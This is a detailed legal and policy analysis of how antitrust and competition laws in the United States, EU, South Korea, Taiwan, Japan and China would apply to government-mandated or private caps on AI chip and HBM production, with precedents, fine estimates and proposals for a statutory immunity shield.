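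If SK hynix and Samsung met to compare their output limits, they would need a separate order covering the meeting. Micron could not rely on the Korean order if that order applied only to production in Korea. If Micron cut output at its factories in other countries to match the Korean limits, a court would examine that decision under the ordinary rules on agreements and parallel conduct.

The agencies' guidelines limit the defence to conduct that a company can carry out entirely within the territory of the government that ordered it. Taiwan could therefore order TSMC to make fewer chips in Hsinchu, but TSMC could not expect the agencies to accept a Taiwanese order as an excuse for agreeing to cut output in Arizona. The American government would have to impose that part of the cap. The United States does not formally recognise Taiwan, but this should not weaken orders for factories on the island,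 because the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 generally applies American laws about foreign governments to Taiwan.

The act of state doctrine would add only limited protection for chipmakers. It would stop a customer from asking an American judge to declare South Korea's quota invalid, but the customer could still try to prove that chipmakers had privately agreed to cut output before the quota existed. In *W.S. Kirkpatrick v. Environmental Tectonics* (1990), a case about bribes for a Nigerian military contract, the Supreme Court held that the doctrine does not block a lawsuit merely because it might embarrass a foreign government.

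### Suits against OPEC

Buyers have also sued governments that limit output. In 1978 the International Association of Machinists, an American trade union, sued OPEC and its 13 member countries over the price of oil. A federal court in California dismissed the case the next year. Foreign governments are generally immune from suit in the United States except over commercial activity, and the judge decided that controlling a country's natural resources was a governmental activity.

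The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in 1981 on a different ground, the act of state doctrine. The court reasoned that an order against OPEC would have meant telling other countries how much of their own oil to produce and could have interfered with American diplomacy. It did not find that OPEC's output limits complied with antitrust law.

Prewitt Enterprises, an Alabama petrol station company, sued OPEC, which ignored the suit. A judge ruled against OPEC in 2001 but later withdrew the order. In 2003 an appeals court held that Prewitt had not validly delivered the legal papers to OPEC, whose headquarters in Vienna has special protection under Austrian law.

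Petrol retailers then sued oil companies for helping to carry out OPEC's limits. In *Spectrum Stores v. Citgo* (2011), an appeals court dismissed that case too. It reasoned that to decide the claims, judges would have to rule on the acts of oil-producing countries and on foreign policy, which the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress.

That ruling could help chipmakers if customers sued them for following output limits that South Korea, Taiwan and Japan had set together. But chipmakers could not claim a government's immunity from suit. A company normally qualifies only if a foreign state directly owns a majority of its shares, and Taiwan's national development fund owns about 6 percent of TSMC. A court might also be less cautious about private sales of chips than about a country's control of its oil, although a production quota set by law would still be a governmental act.

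### The NOPEC bill

Members of Congress have repeatedly tried to remove OPEC's protection with the No Oil Producing and Exporting Cartels Act (NOPEC). E&P, an oil and gas trade publication, reports that the bill would make it illegal for foreign countries to act together to limit the production or distribution of petroleum products. It would also remove their immunity so the Justice Department could sue them. The main versions would stop courts from using the act of state doctrine to dismiss these cases, and would let only the department, not private buyers, bring them.

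Senator Chuck Grassley's office supported the bill, arguing that current law had left the Justice Department powerless to stop OPEC. A similar bill passed the House by 345 votes to 72 and the Senate by 70 to 23 in 2007, but failed after the White House opposed it (Fortune, 2018). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved a later version on 5 May 2022 (Amato, *Anti-OPEC Legislation Advances in Senate*, 2022). Grassley and other senators reintroduced it in March 2023 (EnergyNow, *U.S. senators reintroduce bill to pressure OPEC oil producer group*, 2023).

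Lawmakers have introduced the bill many times since 2000 without enacting it, according to MNI's *Bipartisan Group Of US Lawmakers Reintroduce "NOPEC" Bill*. Bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, so the 2023 version lapsed in January 2025. No version appears to have become law by December 2026.

NOPEC would not affect an AI chip cap because it covers only oil, gas and other petroleum products. But Congress could pass a similar law for semiconductors if American buyers objected to limits that other countries had agreed to without the United States. Opponents of NOPEC have long warned that other countries might retaliate with laws of their own. If the United States joined a chip cap, a country outside it could pass a similar law allowing its courts to hear claims against the American government for restricting chip supply.

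## Competition law in Europe, South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and China

Even if Congress exempted chipmakers from American antitrust law, the European Commission could still fine them, as it fined the DRAM makers in 2010. Authorities in South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and China could also act. All five jurisdictions apply their competition laws to agreements made abroad that affect their own markets. In 2015, Taiwan's Fair Trade Commission fined ten capacitor makers, most of them Japanese, about NT$5.8 billion for exchanging information in meetings outside Taiwan.

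Agreements among rivals to limit output are illegal in all five places. Governments in all five can order companies to limit output, but some need a firmer legal basis than others.

### The rules and the maximum fines

The last column shows fines for a hypothetical chipmaker with worldwide sales of $100 billion a year. It takes part in an output agreement for two years and sells $5 billion of the affected chips a year in each jurisdiction.

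| Jurisdiction | Rule on output limits | Maximum company fine | Maximum in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union | 10 percent of the previous year's worldwide sales | $10 billion |
| South Korea | Article 40 of the Monopoly Regulation and Fair Trade Act | 20 percent of affected sales | $2 billion |
| Taiwan | Articles 14 and 15 of the Fair Trade Act | 10 percent of the previous year's sales, for serious violations | $10 billion |
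| Japan | Articles 2 and 3 of the Antimonopoly Act | Normally 10 percent of affected sales, more for ringleaders and repeat offenders | $1 billion |
| China | Article 17 of the Anti-Monopoly Law | Normally 10 percent of the previous year's sales | $10 billion |

The Taiwanese and Chinese figures assume that the authorities would count worldwide sales. China can also multiply a fine by two to five in especially serious cases. South Korea's government said in December 2025 that it wanted to raise its cap on fines to 30 percent.

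Actual fines are usually far below these limits. *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2002) sets the European ceiling, but the Commission starts its calculation with the company's European sales of the product. It takes up to 30 percent of one year's sales, multiplies that by the number of years the infringement lasted, and adds 15 to 25 percent of a year's sales to deter others. For the imaginary chipmaker, the result would be at most $4.25 billion before adjustments.

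Executives can go to prison for up to five years in Japan and three in South Korea. In Taiwan they face up to three years, but only if the company ignores an order to stop or repeats the offence. China fines individuals up to 1 million yuan. The EU has no criminal penalties of its own for cartels, but its regulation allows member states to punish individuals under national criminal law.

In private claims, European buyers, including indirect purchasers, can recover their full loss but not the triple damages available in the United States. South Korean and Taiwanese courts can award up to triple damages in some cases.

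### When European companies have no room to compete

Article 101(1) prohibits agreements between companies that have the "object or effect" of restricting competition, and specifically mentions those that "limit or control production". If an agreement's object is to restrict competition, the authority does not have to prove that it raised prices or did any other harm. This is close to the American per se rule, except that companies can still seek an exemption under Article 101(3).

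Article 101 covers only companies' own decisions. The leading case is *Commission and France v Ladbroke Racing* (1997), which concerned off-course betting on horse races in France. The European Court of Justice held that companies do not violate the competition rules if national law requires their conduct or removes any possibility of competing. The rules still apply if the law leaves companies some room to compete and they agree not to use it.

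If the German government capped the number of AI chips each factory in the country could produce, the owners would not violate Article 101 by obeying. They would still have to compete on price, and the order would not excuse an agreement about which customers each would supply.

#### The Italian match consortium

In 1923 Italy gave a consortium of match manufacturers the exclusive right to make and sell matches in the country. The finance ministry set the price, and a five-member committee divided production among the companies. A state official chaired the committee, but the consortium and its members held the other four seats. The committee had to consider existing market shares, and its majority decisions needed approval from the state monopolies board.

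A German manufacturer later complained of difficulty selling matches in Italy. The Italian competition authority investigated and found that the companies had gone further than the law required. For example, they often traded quotas, and the consortium had agreed to buy a fixed share of Italy's matches from Swedish Match, its main European competitor. The authority also found that the companies had been free to leave the consortium since 1994.

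In *Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi* (*CIF*, 2003), the consortium argued that Italian law had left no room for competition. The European Court of Justice held that EU countries may not require or encourage cartels, or hand private companies the power to make the state's economic decisions. A competition authority must refuse to apply a national law that does so.

The court then had to decide what should happen to companies that had obeyed such a law:

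- If the law required their conduct, the authority cannot penalise them for what they did before it set the law aside. It can penalise them for continuing once that decision is final.
- If the law only encouraged the conduct or made it easier, the authority can penalise them for the past as well, but must treat the law as a mitigating factor.

The court left it to the Italian judges to decide whether the match companies had been free to compete.

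A national AI chip cap could run into the same problem if producers controlled the quota committee. The companies would be safe from fines while the law required them to follow the committee's decisions, but a competition authority could end that protection. They would be safer if officials set the quotas. Industry experts can take part if they serve the public interest and the government keeps the final say. In *Reiff* (1993), the court accepted German road-haulage rates set by boards of industry experts, partly because the experts did not take instructions from their companies and the transport minister could overrule them.

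The EU could avoid a conflict between national and European law by setting the quotas itself. It did this for steel in October 1980 under the European Coal and Steel Community Treaty, which allowed the Commission to limit each company's output during a "manifest crisis". After the quotas ended in June 1988, makers of steel beams went on fixing prices and sharing markets, and in 1994 the Commission fined them about 104 million ecus (the forerunner of the euro). The steel treaty has expired, so the EU would need new legislation to set quotas for chips. The European Chips Act of 2023 lets the Commission require some chipmakers to prioritize particular orders during a shortage, but it does not let the Commission make them produce fewer chips.

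#### Orders from outside the EU

It is less clear whether SK hynix could defend itself in Europe by citing a South Korean order. In the *Wood Pulp* case (1988), American exporters argued that the Webb-Pomerene Act exempted their export association from US antitrust law. The European Court of Justice found no conflict between the two legal systems, because the American law allowed export cartels but did not require them. The court did not have to decide what would happen if a foreign government required one. A binding Korean quota would give SK hynix a much better argument than the wood-pulp exporters had, but getting the Commission's agreement before the cap began would be safer.

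### The Irish plan to cut beef capacity

Ireland had too many beef-processing plants in the late 1990s. A study commissioned by the government and the industry recommended reducing the number of processors from 20 to between four and six, and in 1999 a task force set up by the agriculture minister reached similar conclusions. Both recommended that the processors that stayed compensate those that left.

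Ten companies with about 93 percent of the market formed the Beef Industry Development Society (BIDS) in 2002 to carry out the plan. Some of them would close plants that handled about 420,000 cattle a year, a quarter of the industry's capacity. The companies that left would not compete in Irish beef processing for two years or use their land for beef processing for five years. They could sell their equipment only abroad or, as spare parts, to the companies that remained.

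The remaining companies would pay €2 for each animal up to their usual volume and €11 for each one above it. A company that usually processed 100,000 cattle would pay €200,000. Increasing its output by 20 percent, to 120,000, would more than double its bill, to €420,000.

Ireland's Competition Authority sued in 2003. BIDS won in the High Court, but the authority appealed to the Supreme Court, which asked the European Court of Justice whether the plan had the object of restricting competition. BIDS argued that it only wanted to remove wasteful capacity. The remaining companies could still set their own prices and meet all demand, up to 90 percent of which came from outside Ireland.

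In *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd* (2008), the European Court of Justice rejected these arguments. Each company had to decide independently how to deal with overcapacity, by competing harder or merging with a rival. The €11 levy discouraged companies from expanding, and the restrictions on closed plants made it harder for new competitors to enter. The companies' wish to solve an industry crisis was irrelevant under Article 101(1) and could count only towards an exemption. The European Commission (2008) welcomed the ruling as confirmation that agreements to restrict capacity or production are hardcore restrictions.

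The case returned to Ireland so that BIDS could try to prove that it deserved an exemption. BIDS dropped its claim in January 2011, before the court had decided, and agreed to pay a substantial part of the authority's costs, according to *Beef Industry Development Society investigation* (2011) by the CCPC, the authority's successor.

Chipmakers that agreed to limit output for safety could expect the same answer under Article 101(1) as the beef companies. An official report and a ministerial task force supported the beef companies' plan, but no law required them to close plants. An agreement to cancel chip factories would resemble that plan more closely than a temporary slowdown would, because it would remove capacity that might be expensive to replace.

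### Could safety justify an exemption?

To receive an exemption under Article 101(3), companies must prove all four of the following:

1. The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction is indispensable to achieving that benefit.
4. The companies cannot eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

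The Commission used to be more lenient toward struggling industries. It exempted joint capacity cuts by makers of synthetic fibres in 1984 and Dutch bricks in 1994. After the beef case, the Irish Competition Authority's *Notice on Agreements to Reduce Capacity* (2011) advised companies not to rely on either decision. It argued that the Commission had asked whether the restrictions were necessary to reduce capacity, when it should have asked whether they were necessary to make the industry more efficient and benefit consumers.

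A washing-machine agreement is a better precedent for a safety limit. In 1999 the Commission exempted an agreement among manufacturers to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient machines in Europe. It estimated that buyers would recover the extra cost of a machine through lower electricity bills within nine to 40 months, and that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost. The companies still competed on price and quality and did not limit the total number of machines.

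The Commission's 2023 horizontal guidelines, which explain how it judges agreements among competitors, have a chapter on sustainability. It covers social goals and human rights as well as the environment, so chipmakers could argue that it includes preventing an AI disaster. Companies may count benefits to society at large if the people who pay more are largely among those who benefit, and if the benefit to them makes up for the harm. A disaster that threatened everyone would also threaten chip buyers, which would help chipmakers meet the first condition.

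The second would be harder to meet. In the earlier example, a 30 percent cut in output cost AI chip buyers about $3.9 billion a year. If European buyers paid $1 billion of that and a disaster would cost them $1 trillion, the limit would have to reduce the chance of a disaster by at least 0.1 percentage points a year to be worthwhile for them. It may well do so, but companies need verifiable evidence of a benefit's likelihood and size, and nobody has a reliable way to measure such a small change in risk.

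Chipmakers would also have to show why less restrictive measures would not be enough, as governments would have to under trade law. Finally, an agreement among the three HBM makers would cover almost the whole market. The guidelines allow some industry-wide agreements if companies still compete vigorously on something important. But companies that all expect to sell their entire quotas have little reason to offer lower prices.

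A private output limit is therefore very unlikely to qualify. The guidelines are more lenient toward a safety standard, such as one for fitting chips with a tracking device, if companies can choose whether to adopt it and it does not raise prices much. An agreement to stop making one unusually dangerous type of chip would also be easier to defend than a cap on all AI chips, but it would need strong evidence about that type.

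Companies can ask the European Commission for informal guidance on new legal questions. The Commission can also declare, in the public interest, that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement. Both options would be more useful for details of a government cap than for a private agreement to cut output.

### South Korea

Because so much HBM is made in South Korea, a cap would need a firm basis in Korean law. Article 40 prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict production. Since the end of 2021, it has also prohibited certain agreements to exchange information about prices or output. If companies exchange the information they need to act in the same way and then do so, the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) can presume that they had an agreement. The American courts that heard the DRAM supply suits had no such presumption.

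Article 116 exempts legitimate acts that companies carry out under another statute or an order based on one. South Korea's Supreme Court interprets this narrowly. The other statute must specifically allow an exception to free competition, and the companies may do only what is necessary under it. A law that let the industry minister set a yearly HBM limit for each company would probably qualify, but one that merely told companies to "cooperate to stabilise supply" probably would not.

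South Korea's government can already direct companies' production plans in an emergency under the Price Stabilization Act, as it did with face masks in 2020. But that power is meant for shortages and price surges, and an HBM cap would make both worse.

Informal requests from officials give much weaker protection. KFTC guidelines treat them as a possible reason to reduce a fine if no statute authorised the conduct. Such requests can also help companies show that they had no agreement. The KFTC fined makers of soju, a Korean spirit, after they raised prices by similar amounts, but in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled for the companies. The National Tax Service had controlled price increases in practice, and the other companies could simply have followed the market leader once the tax service had approved its increase.

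Companies can also apply to the KFTC before making an agreement. It may approve joint conduct for any of these purposes:

- restructuring an industry to overcome a recession
- research and technology development
- making terms of trade more rational
- improving the competitiveness of small and medium-sized businesses

None of these fits a safety limit on HBM well. Samsung and SK hynix are not small, and the industry is booming. They could apply for approval of joint research into chip tracking, but that approval would not let them cut output together.

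### Taiwan

TSMC has no close rival in the most advanced logic chips, so a Taiwanese cap on their output might apply to only one company. TSMC could obey the cap without an exemption from cartel law, because it would not be agreeing with a competitor, but it would need an exemption to coordinate its output with Samsung or Intel.

Taiwan's Fair Trade Act covers agreements on quantity as well as price, including informal understandings that are not legally binding. The Taiwanese Fair Trade Commission can infer an understanding from market conditions, costs, profits and whether the companies' conduct makes economic sense.

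Under Article 46, another law can take priority over the Fair Trade Act if it does not conflict with that act's purposes, which include fair competition. A law that let chipmakers divide the market in private might therefore not qualify. An order that gave each company a fixed limit would be much safer. The legislature could remove the doubt by stating in a chip law that the Fair Trade Act does not apply to the quotas.

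Taiwan's Fair Trade Commission can also approve agreements in eight categories if they benefit the economy as a whole and the public interest. Most of the categories cover cooperation such as joint research, common standards and exports. One expressly allows companies to limit production, but only in a downturn, when prices have fallen below average cost and companies are struggling to stay in business or have produced too much. Another covers agreements needed for industrial development, innovation or efficiency, and chipmakers might try to use it to get a safety limit approved. Approval lasts up to five years, and the commission can attach conditions or renew it.

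### Japan's oil cartel cases

Micron makes DRAM in Hiroshima, Japan, at a plant it acquired when it bought Elpida. Japan's Antimonopoly Act prohibits competitors from jointly limiting production if this substantially restrains competition and is "contrary to the public interest". Until 1999, the act also allowed companies to form recession cartels with official approval.

Two criminal cases from the 1970s oil crisis show how Japanese courts treat companies that restrict competition with a ministry's encouragement. Both involved MITI, the trade ministry that later asked chipmakers to cut output.

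The Tokyo High Court decided both cases on 26 September 1980. The first concerned the Petroleum Association of Japan, which in 1972 and 1973 had decided how much crude oil each refiner could process. MITI was trying to manage the country's oil supply through informal guidance and relied on the association to divide the total. The court held that the association had restrained competition and that the guidance did not make this lawful. But it acquitted the association and two of its officials because MITI had supported such arrangements for years, which gave them good reason to think they were acting legally.

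In the second case, twelve oil companies had agreed on a series of price increases during 1973 and sought MITI's approval for them. The Tokyo High Court convicted the companies and 14 executives, and the Supreme Court upheld most of the convictions in February 1984. The Supreme Court accepted that MITI could give guidance without a specific statute if the guidance was necessary, used reasonable methods and did not undermine the basic purpose of the Antimonopoly Act, and that companies could lawfully cooperate with such guidance. But MITI's control over price increases did not excuse the companies for agreeing on them first.

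The acquittal in the production case would do little to help chipmakers today, because they could hardly claim to be unaware of the legal risk more than 40 years after the rulings. The Japan Fair Trade Commission also warns ministries in its guidance that informal requests about output can lead to cartels, and that following such a request does not by itself exempt a company from the Antimonopoly Act. The 1980 and 1984 rulings may help explain why MITI did not assign volumes to individual chipmakers in 1987.

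The 1984 ruling leaves a small opening for a safety argument. Japan's Supreme Court said that a cartel might, in exceptional cases, not be "contrary to the public interest" if the interest it protects outweighs free competition and the agreement is consistent with the ultimate purpose of the Antimonopoly Act. Preventing an AI catastrophe is an obvious candidate for such an interest. However, the oil companies failed to persuade the court even during a national energy crisis, and a chipmaker would take a considerable risk by relying on this exception. If a Japanese statute set each factory's quota, chipmakers would not need the exception.

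### China

China's Anti-Monopoly Law, last amended in 2022, prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit production or sales. Article 20 exempts agreements for several purposes, including serving public interests such as energy conservation, environmental protection and disaster relief, and dealing with a serious fall in sales or obvious overproduction during a recession.

A company that claims either of these exemptions must also prove that the agreement will not severely restrict competition and that consumers will share the benefits. Preventing an AI disaster could count as in the public interest, but an agreement that covered almost all HBM would have trouble meeting the other requirements.

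Two further exemptions do not require companies to meet these conditions. One protects legitimate interests in foreign trade, and the other covers other circumstances specified by a law or by the State Council, China's cabinet. The State Council could therefore exempt a chip cap without new legislation.

Relying on an order from a lower-level official would be much riskier. The Anti-Monopoly Law forbids officials from abusing their powers by making companies form cartels. Under rules that China's competition authority issued in 2023, a company that follows such an order still breaks the law, though it can ask for a lower penalty if it proves that officials forced it to take part.

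#### The 2017–2018 DRAM inquiry

DRAM prices rose steeply in 2016 and 2017, and Chinese phone and computer makers complained. In December 2017 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which then enforced the law against price fixing, raised the matter with Samsung. In February 2018, South Korean media reported that the NDRC and Samsung had signed a memorandum of understanding on cooperation in the chip industry. The memorandum could reportedly lead to more Samsung investment in China and smaller price increases, but neither side published the text.

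Chinese scrutiny continued after the memorandum. That spring, China moved the NDRC's antitrust work to a new agency, the State Administration for Market Regulation. At the end of May, the agency's officials visited the Chinese offices of Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. All three companies confirmed the visits, according to Kubota's *China launches probe of foreign chip makers*. Arab News quoted a source who called the investigation China's first of this kind, and noted that high chip prices had hit Chinese manufacturers especially hard because their profit margins were low.

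In November 2018 a senior Chinese official said investigators had found a large amount of evidence. Prices were already falling, and China never announced a decision or a fine. The inquiry therefore does not show whether the three companies had an agreement.

China may also have been using the inquiry to gain leverage over foreign chipmakers as well as to lower prices, a possibility raised in Kubota's report. A private arrangement with one company is a poor model for a chip cap because the other companies could not know what it allowed. If China did not join an international cap, its regulator would have a legal reason and a strong commercial reason to investigate the producers that complied with it.

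### Memory-price inquiries in 2025 and 2026

No competition authority in these five jurisdictions is publicly known to have opened an inquiry into DRAM or HBM output during the latest price increases. The American class action that survived a motion to dismiss in November 2026 is a private case.

On 15 July 2026, South Korean prosecutors searched the Korean offices of three memory interface chip makers, Montage Technology of China, Renesas of Japan and Rambus of the United States, according to IT之家's *涉嫌“串通价格* (2026). These chips manage the flow of data between processors and DRAM. Prosecutors suspected the companies of coordinating the prices they charged Samsung and other customers, and planned to examine whether they had exchanged information.

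The DRAM makers would be the victims in that case and could seek compensation if prosecutors proved it. The three suspected companies together hold more than 93 percent of their market, a share similar to the DRAM makers' share of theirs. Prosecutors reportedly found the evidence themselves. The same team had recently charged companies and senior executives over flour, sugar and electricity contracts, so Korean chipmakers cannot assume that their importance to the economy would protect them.

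China has been monitoring memory prices, though not necessarily for signs of a cartel. SMM's *Storage Chip Prices Continue to Rise and Spread Downstream* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the NDRC's price-monitoring centre attributed the increases since September 2025 to "explosive" demand and a severe capacity shortage. The centre recommended monitoring the effect on other products. The NDRC no longer enforces antitrust law, but its interest in memory prices in 2017 came only months before the competition inquiry.

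### Where an order, a statute or a treaty would be enough

Treaties can have more direct legal force in some of these places than in the United States. South Korea's constitution gives ratified treaties the same effect as domestic law, and Japanese and EU courts can apply a treaty directly if its terms are precise enough. But a treaty requiring South Korea to limit HBM production would not specify how much SK hynix should make.

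The European guidelines allow companies to agree to obey precise requirements or prohibitions in a binding treaty, even if a government has not fully put them into national law. If a treaty banned chips above a certain power, companies could probably agree not to make them, but they could not use the same rule to divide a national total among themselves. Taiwan, which is not a member of the United Nations and takes part in few multilateral treaties, would probably need a domestic law anyway.

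The table assumes that companies do not discuss prices or cut output below the official limit.

| Jurisdiction | A binding order with a limit for each company | A statute that lets competitors divide the total | A treaty without a domestic law |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, if the company has no choice and the order is consistent with EU law | Possibly, if the EU passes it; a national statute could lose its effect | Only for precise rules that companies can follow directly |
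| South Korea | Yes, if a statute authorises it | Yes, if it specifically permits the agreement | Unlikely unless it sets duties for companies |
| Taiwan | Yes, if a statute authorises it and does not conflict with the Fair Trade Act's purposes | Probably, if it expressly overrides the Fair Trade Act | No |
| Japan | Yes, if a statute authorises it; informal guidance is risky | Yes, if it contains an express exemption | Unlikely unless it sets duties for companies |
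| China | Yes, if it rests on national law or a State Council measure | Yes; a State Council exemption could also be enough | Unlikely without a law or State Council measure |

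## What a legal shield for a chip cap would have to say

A statute that caps AI chip production could protect a company that only obeys its quota without mentioning antitrust law. Protection is less certain for related activities, such as companies comparing forecasts or trading parts of their quotas. Congress would have to decide which of these activities to protect and describe them precisely, because courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly.

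Suppose three companies make all the world's AI chips, and also make memory. Last year the American company made 1 million AI chips, the Korean one 2.5 million and the Japanese one 1.5 million. Their governments sign a treaty that caps output at 70 percent of last year's total, or 3.5 million chips. Congress passes a statute to carry out the treaty, with quotas of 700,000 for the American company, 1.75 million for the Korean one and 1.05 million for the Japanese one. The statute does not mention antitrust law.

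### What the companies could owe

Suppose a chip would cost $20,000 if the three companies competed on price under the cap, but they secretly agree to charge $25,000. American customers buy 2 million chips directly from them for $50 billion. The overcharge is $5,000 a chip, or 20 percent of the price paid, so the customers lose $10 billion. A court would triple that to $30 billion and add the customers' legal fees.

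This sum leaves out the effect of the cap itself. With the demand elasticity of 0.8 used earlier, cutting output to 70 percent would have raised the price from about $12,800 to $20,000. Buyers of 2 million chips would pay about $14.4 billion more because of the cap, and could not recover that money from companies that had only obeyed the cap. In court, the companies would try to attribute as much of the price increase as possible to the cap.

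Members of a cartel are jointly and severally liable, so customers can collect the whole judgment from any one of them. A company that pays more than its share cannot make the others contribute. If some members settle, the court subtracts only what they paid.

Suppose the Korean company settles for $2 billion and the Japanese company for $1 billion, and the American company loses at trial. The American company owes the remaining $27 billion, although its sales were only $10 billion, a fifth of the total. The Antitrust Modernization Commission, a bipartisan body that Congress set up to review antitrust law, acknowledged in its *Report and Recommendations* (2007) that these rules push defendants to settle even weak claims. It proposed subtracting from the total liability either the settlements or the settling companies' share of that liability, whichever is greater. If liability were divided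 by share of sales, the American company would then owe $6 billion.

### Claims under state law

A federal exemption that covered only federal antitrust law would leave the companies exposed to claims by indirect purchasers under state law. The leading case is *California v. ARC America Corp.* (1989). Four states had bought cement indirectly, through products and construction work, and alleged that cement producers had fixed prices nationwide. Several producers settled, creating a fund of more than $32 million. When the states claimed part of the fund under state law, direct purchasers objected. The lower courts agreed that federal law displaced the states' claims, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed.

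The Supreme Court reversed. Federal law can preempt, or displace, state law in three ways: Congress can do it expressly, federal law can take over a whole field, or the two laws can conflict. Justice Byron White found none of these. He noted that 21 states already had antitrust laws when Congress passed the Sherman Act, and that Congress had meant to add to state remedies. A state law does not conflict with federal law merely because it makes a company pay more than federal law requires.

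Chipmakers could not safely rely on a conflict between the cap and state law to defeat state antitrust claims. No state antitrust law would require the Korean company to exceed its quota. If the federal statute allowed but did not require the companies to attend a planning meeting, they could comply with both federal and state law by staying away. They could still argue that a state claim would obstruct the treaty, but a clause expressly preempting state antitrust law would be much safer. White cited two laws for comparison, the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 and the Export Trading Company Act of 1982.

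Suppose the direct buyers pass on $8 billion of their $10 billion loss, half of it to customers in states that let indirect purchasers claim triple damages. Those customers could seek $12 billion. The direct buyers could still seek $30 billion, triple their full loss, because federal law generally does not let a cartel subtract what its customers passed on. The California Supreme Court has held that California law generally rules out that subtraction too. The companies could therefore owe up to $42 billion for a $10 billion loss.

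The Antitrust Modernization Commission found that 36 states and the District of Columbia allowed indirect purchasers to sue. It proposed hearing all the claims in one federal court and limiting total damages to three times the direct purchasers' overcharge, which would be $30 billion here.

A preemption clause should cover state antitrust, unfair-competition and consumer-protection claims, but only when they challenge acts that the federal statute protects. If it removed every state claim about chip prices, most people who bought computers containing price-fixed chips could not recover anything.

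### Seven acts under the cap

#### Obeying the quota

The Korean company takes little antitrust risk by stopping production at 1.75 million chips if South Korea has ordered that limit, but more if the treaty is the only basis for it.

The American statute should give full immunity, not just a defence, to a company that stays within a quota set by the American regulator or by a partner government's matching order.

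The company would also face claims outside antitrust law, such as breach of contract. Suppose it has promised 500,000 chips to a Texas data-centre operator and can now deliver only 350,000. The oil-sharing statute, *International voluntary agreements* in the U.S. Code, provides a defence if emergency action under an approved plan was the main cause of the breach. Congress could include the same defence in a chip statute, but should deny it to a company that broke its contract to sell the same chips to someone else at a higher price.

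#### Jointly proposing shares

Before the regulator sets the quotas, the three companies jointly propose 900,000 chips for the American company, 1.6 million for the Korean company and 1 million for the Japanese company. Proposing shares to American officials is protected lobbying. But the arrangement could look like a private division of the market if the regulator adopts the proposal without checking it, or if the companies promise one another to follow it whatever the regulator decides.

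A limit on total output would have raised the price however the companies divided it. Customers might therefore struggle to prove that the division caused them a loss, though prosecutors would not have to prove any loss.

The chip-cap statute does not need to protect joint proposals, because a regulator could take a separate application from each company, as the DEA does for drug quotas. The oil-sharing statute protects companies while they develop a plan because they have to help design it.

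#### Exchanging production forecasts

The Korean company tells its rivals that equipment problems will hold its output to 1.6 million chips, 150,000 below its quota. The rivals now know supply will be tighter than customers expect, and can raise their prices. American courts usually judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason, but an exchange can also be evidence of an agreement on prices or output. European and South Korean law are stricter.

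Companies should send their forecasts only to the regulator, which should be careful about what it publishes. If it released a monthly total, each company could subtract its own output and learn what the other two had made together. An annual total published several months late would be less useful to a cartel.

The treaty's governing council would also need production data, which could pass from the council to a government and then to that country's producer. A related oil provision, the U.S. Code's *Exchange of information with International Energy Agency*, lets the president stop transfers that would harm competition. People who expect a transfer to damage them can ask the president to change the procedures. A chip statute should include both safeguards. It should protect rivals that exchange data directly only if the regulator has ordered the exchange, for example to plan the safe closure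 of production lines.

#### Trading quota

The American company buys the right to make 350,000 chips from the Japanese company and leaves it unused. World output falls by 10 percent, to 3.15 million chips. With an elasticity of 0.8, the price rises by about 14 percent, from $20,000 to $22,800. The contract would have much the same effect as an agreement to cut output, and a court could treat it as one.

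The statute should therefore protect a transfer only if the regulator has approved it and the buyer uses the quota. Both governments would have to approve this trade, because it moves production from Japan to the United States. The statute should not protect side agreements, such as a promise by the Japanese company to stop selling to certain customers.

#### Agreeing prices

The shield should not remove the $30 billion claim for fixing the price at $25,000. The companies can obey the treaty's limit on chip production without agreeing on a price. At $25,000, customers would buy only about 2.9 million chips worldwide, so the price agreement would also leave part of the permitted supply unsold.

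The statute should state that antitrust law applies in full to prices, customers and terms of sale. If governments think the market price under the cap is too high, they can set a ceiling themselves. The oil-sharing programme is a precedent. The U.S. Code lets the president make rules on both quantities and prices for international oil allocation. The president must first send Congress the rule and a finding that the programme requires it.

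#### Cutting uncapped memory in step

If each AI chip uses eight stacks of HBM, the cap reduces demand from 40 million to 28 million stacks a year. All three companies could then cut HBM output by 30 percent without an agreement. But they could use the spare capacity to make ordinary DRAM for phones and computers. If they all cut ordinary DRAM by 10 percent in the same quarter instead, the AI chip cap would not explain it.

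Customers would still need plus factors to show that the companies had agreed. Regular meetings about the cap would have given the companies opportunities to agree, which is another reason to keep transcripts.

The statute should define the capped chips by technical measures and protect nothing else. The oil defence covers acts specified in an approved plan or "within the reasonable contemplation of" it. That phrase is too loose for chips, because the companies could argue that everyone expected the cap to affect memory production.

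#### Continuing after the cap lapses

Suppose the cap expires on 31 December 2030, and at the end of 2031 the three companies are still making AI chips at exactly their old quotas. Low output in January would be understandable, since chips take months to make and a closed production line takes time to reopen. A full year at the quotas would be much more suspicious. Each company might have decided separately that it preferred high prices, but if they agreed to continue, they would be running an ordinary cartel.

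When a chip statute's protection expires, it should still cover acts done before that date but not later ones, as the oil-sharing statute does. It should also allow a short transition for chips already in production. The regulator should end any exchange of production plans several months before the cap expires, so that each company plans its 2031 output independently.

### Broad or narrow immunity

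The main argument for broad immunity is that fear of liability also deters lawful cooperation. An article in Just Security reports that in-house lawyers at AI companies hesitate to let researchers contact counterparts at rivals, even about security. A chipmaker facing a possible $30 billion judgment might refuse to attend a meeting on closing factories safely. Japan and South Korea might also hesitate to sign the treaty if cooperating could expose their companies to triple damages in the United States.

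The Antitrust Modernization Commission took the opposite view. It wanted exemptions to be rare, and advised Congress to consider three things before granting one:

- whether the conduct could break antitrust law at all
- how much the exemption would harm consumers
- whether some other goal of society outweighs that harm

Companies that want an exemption should have to provide the evidence and show that the exemption is the least restrictive way to reach the goal.

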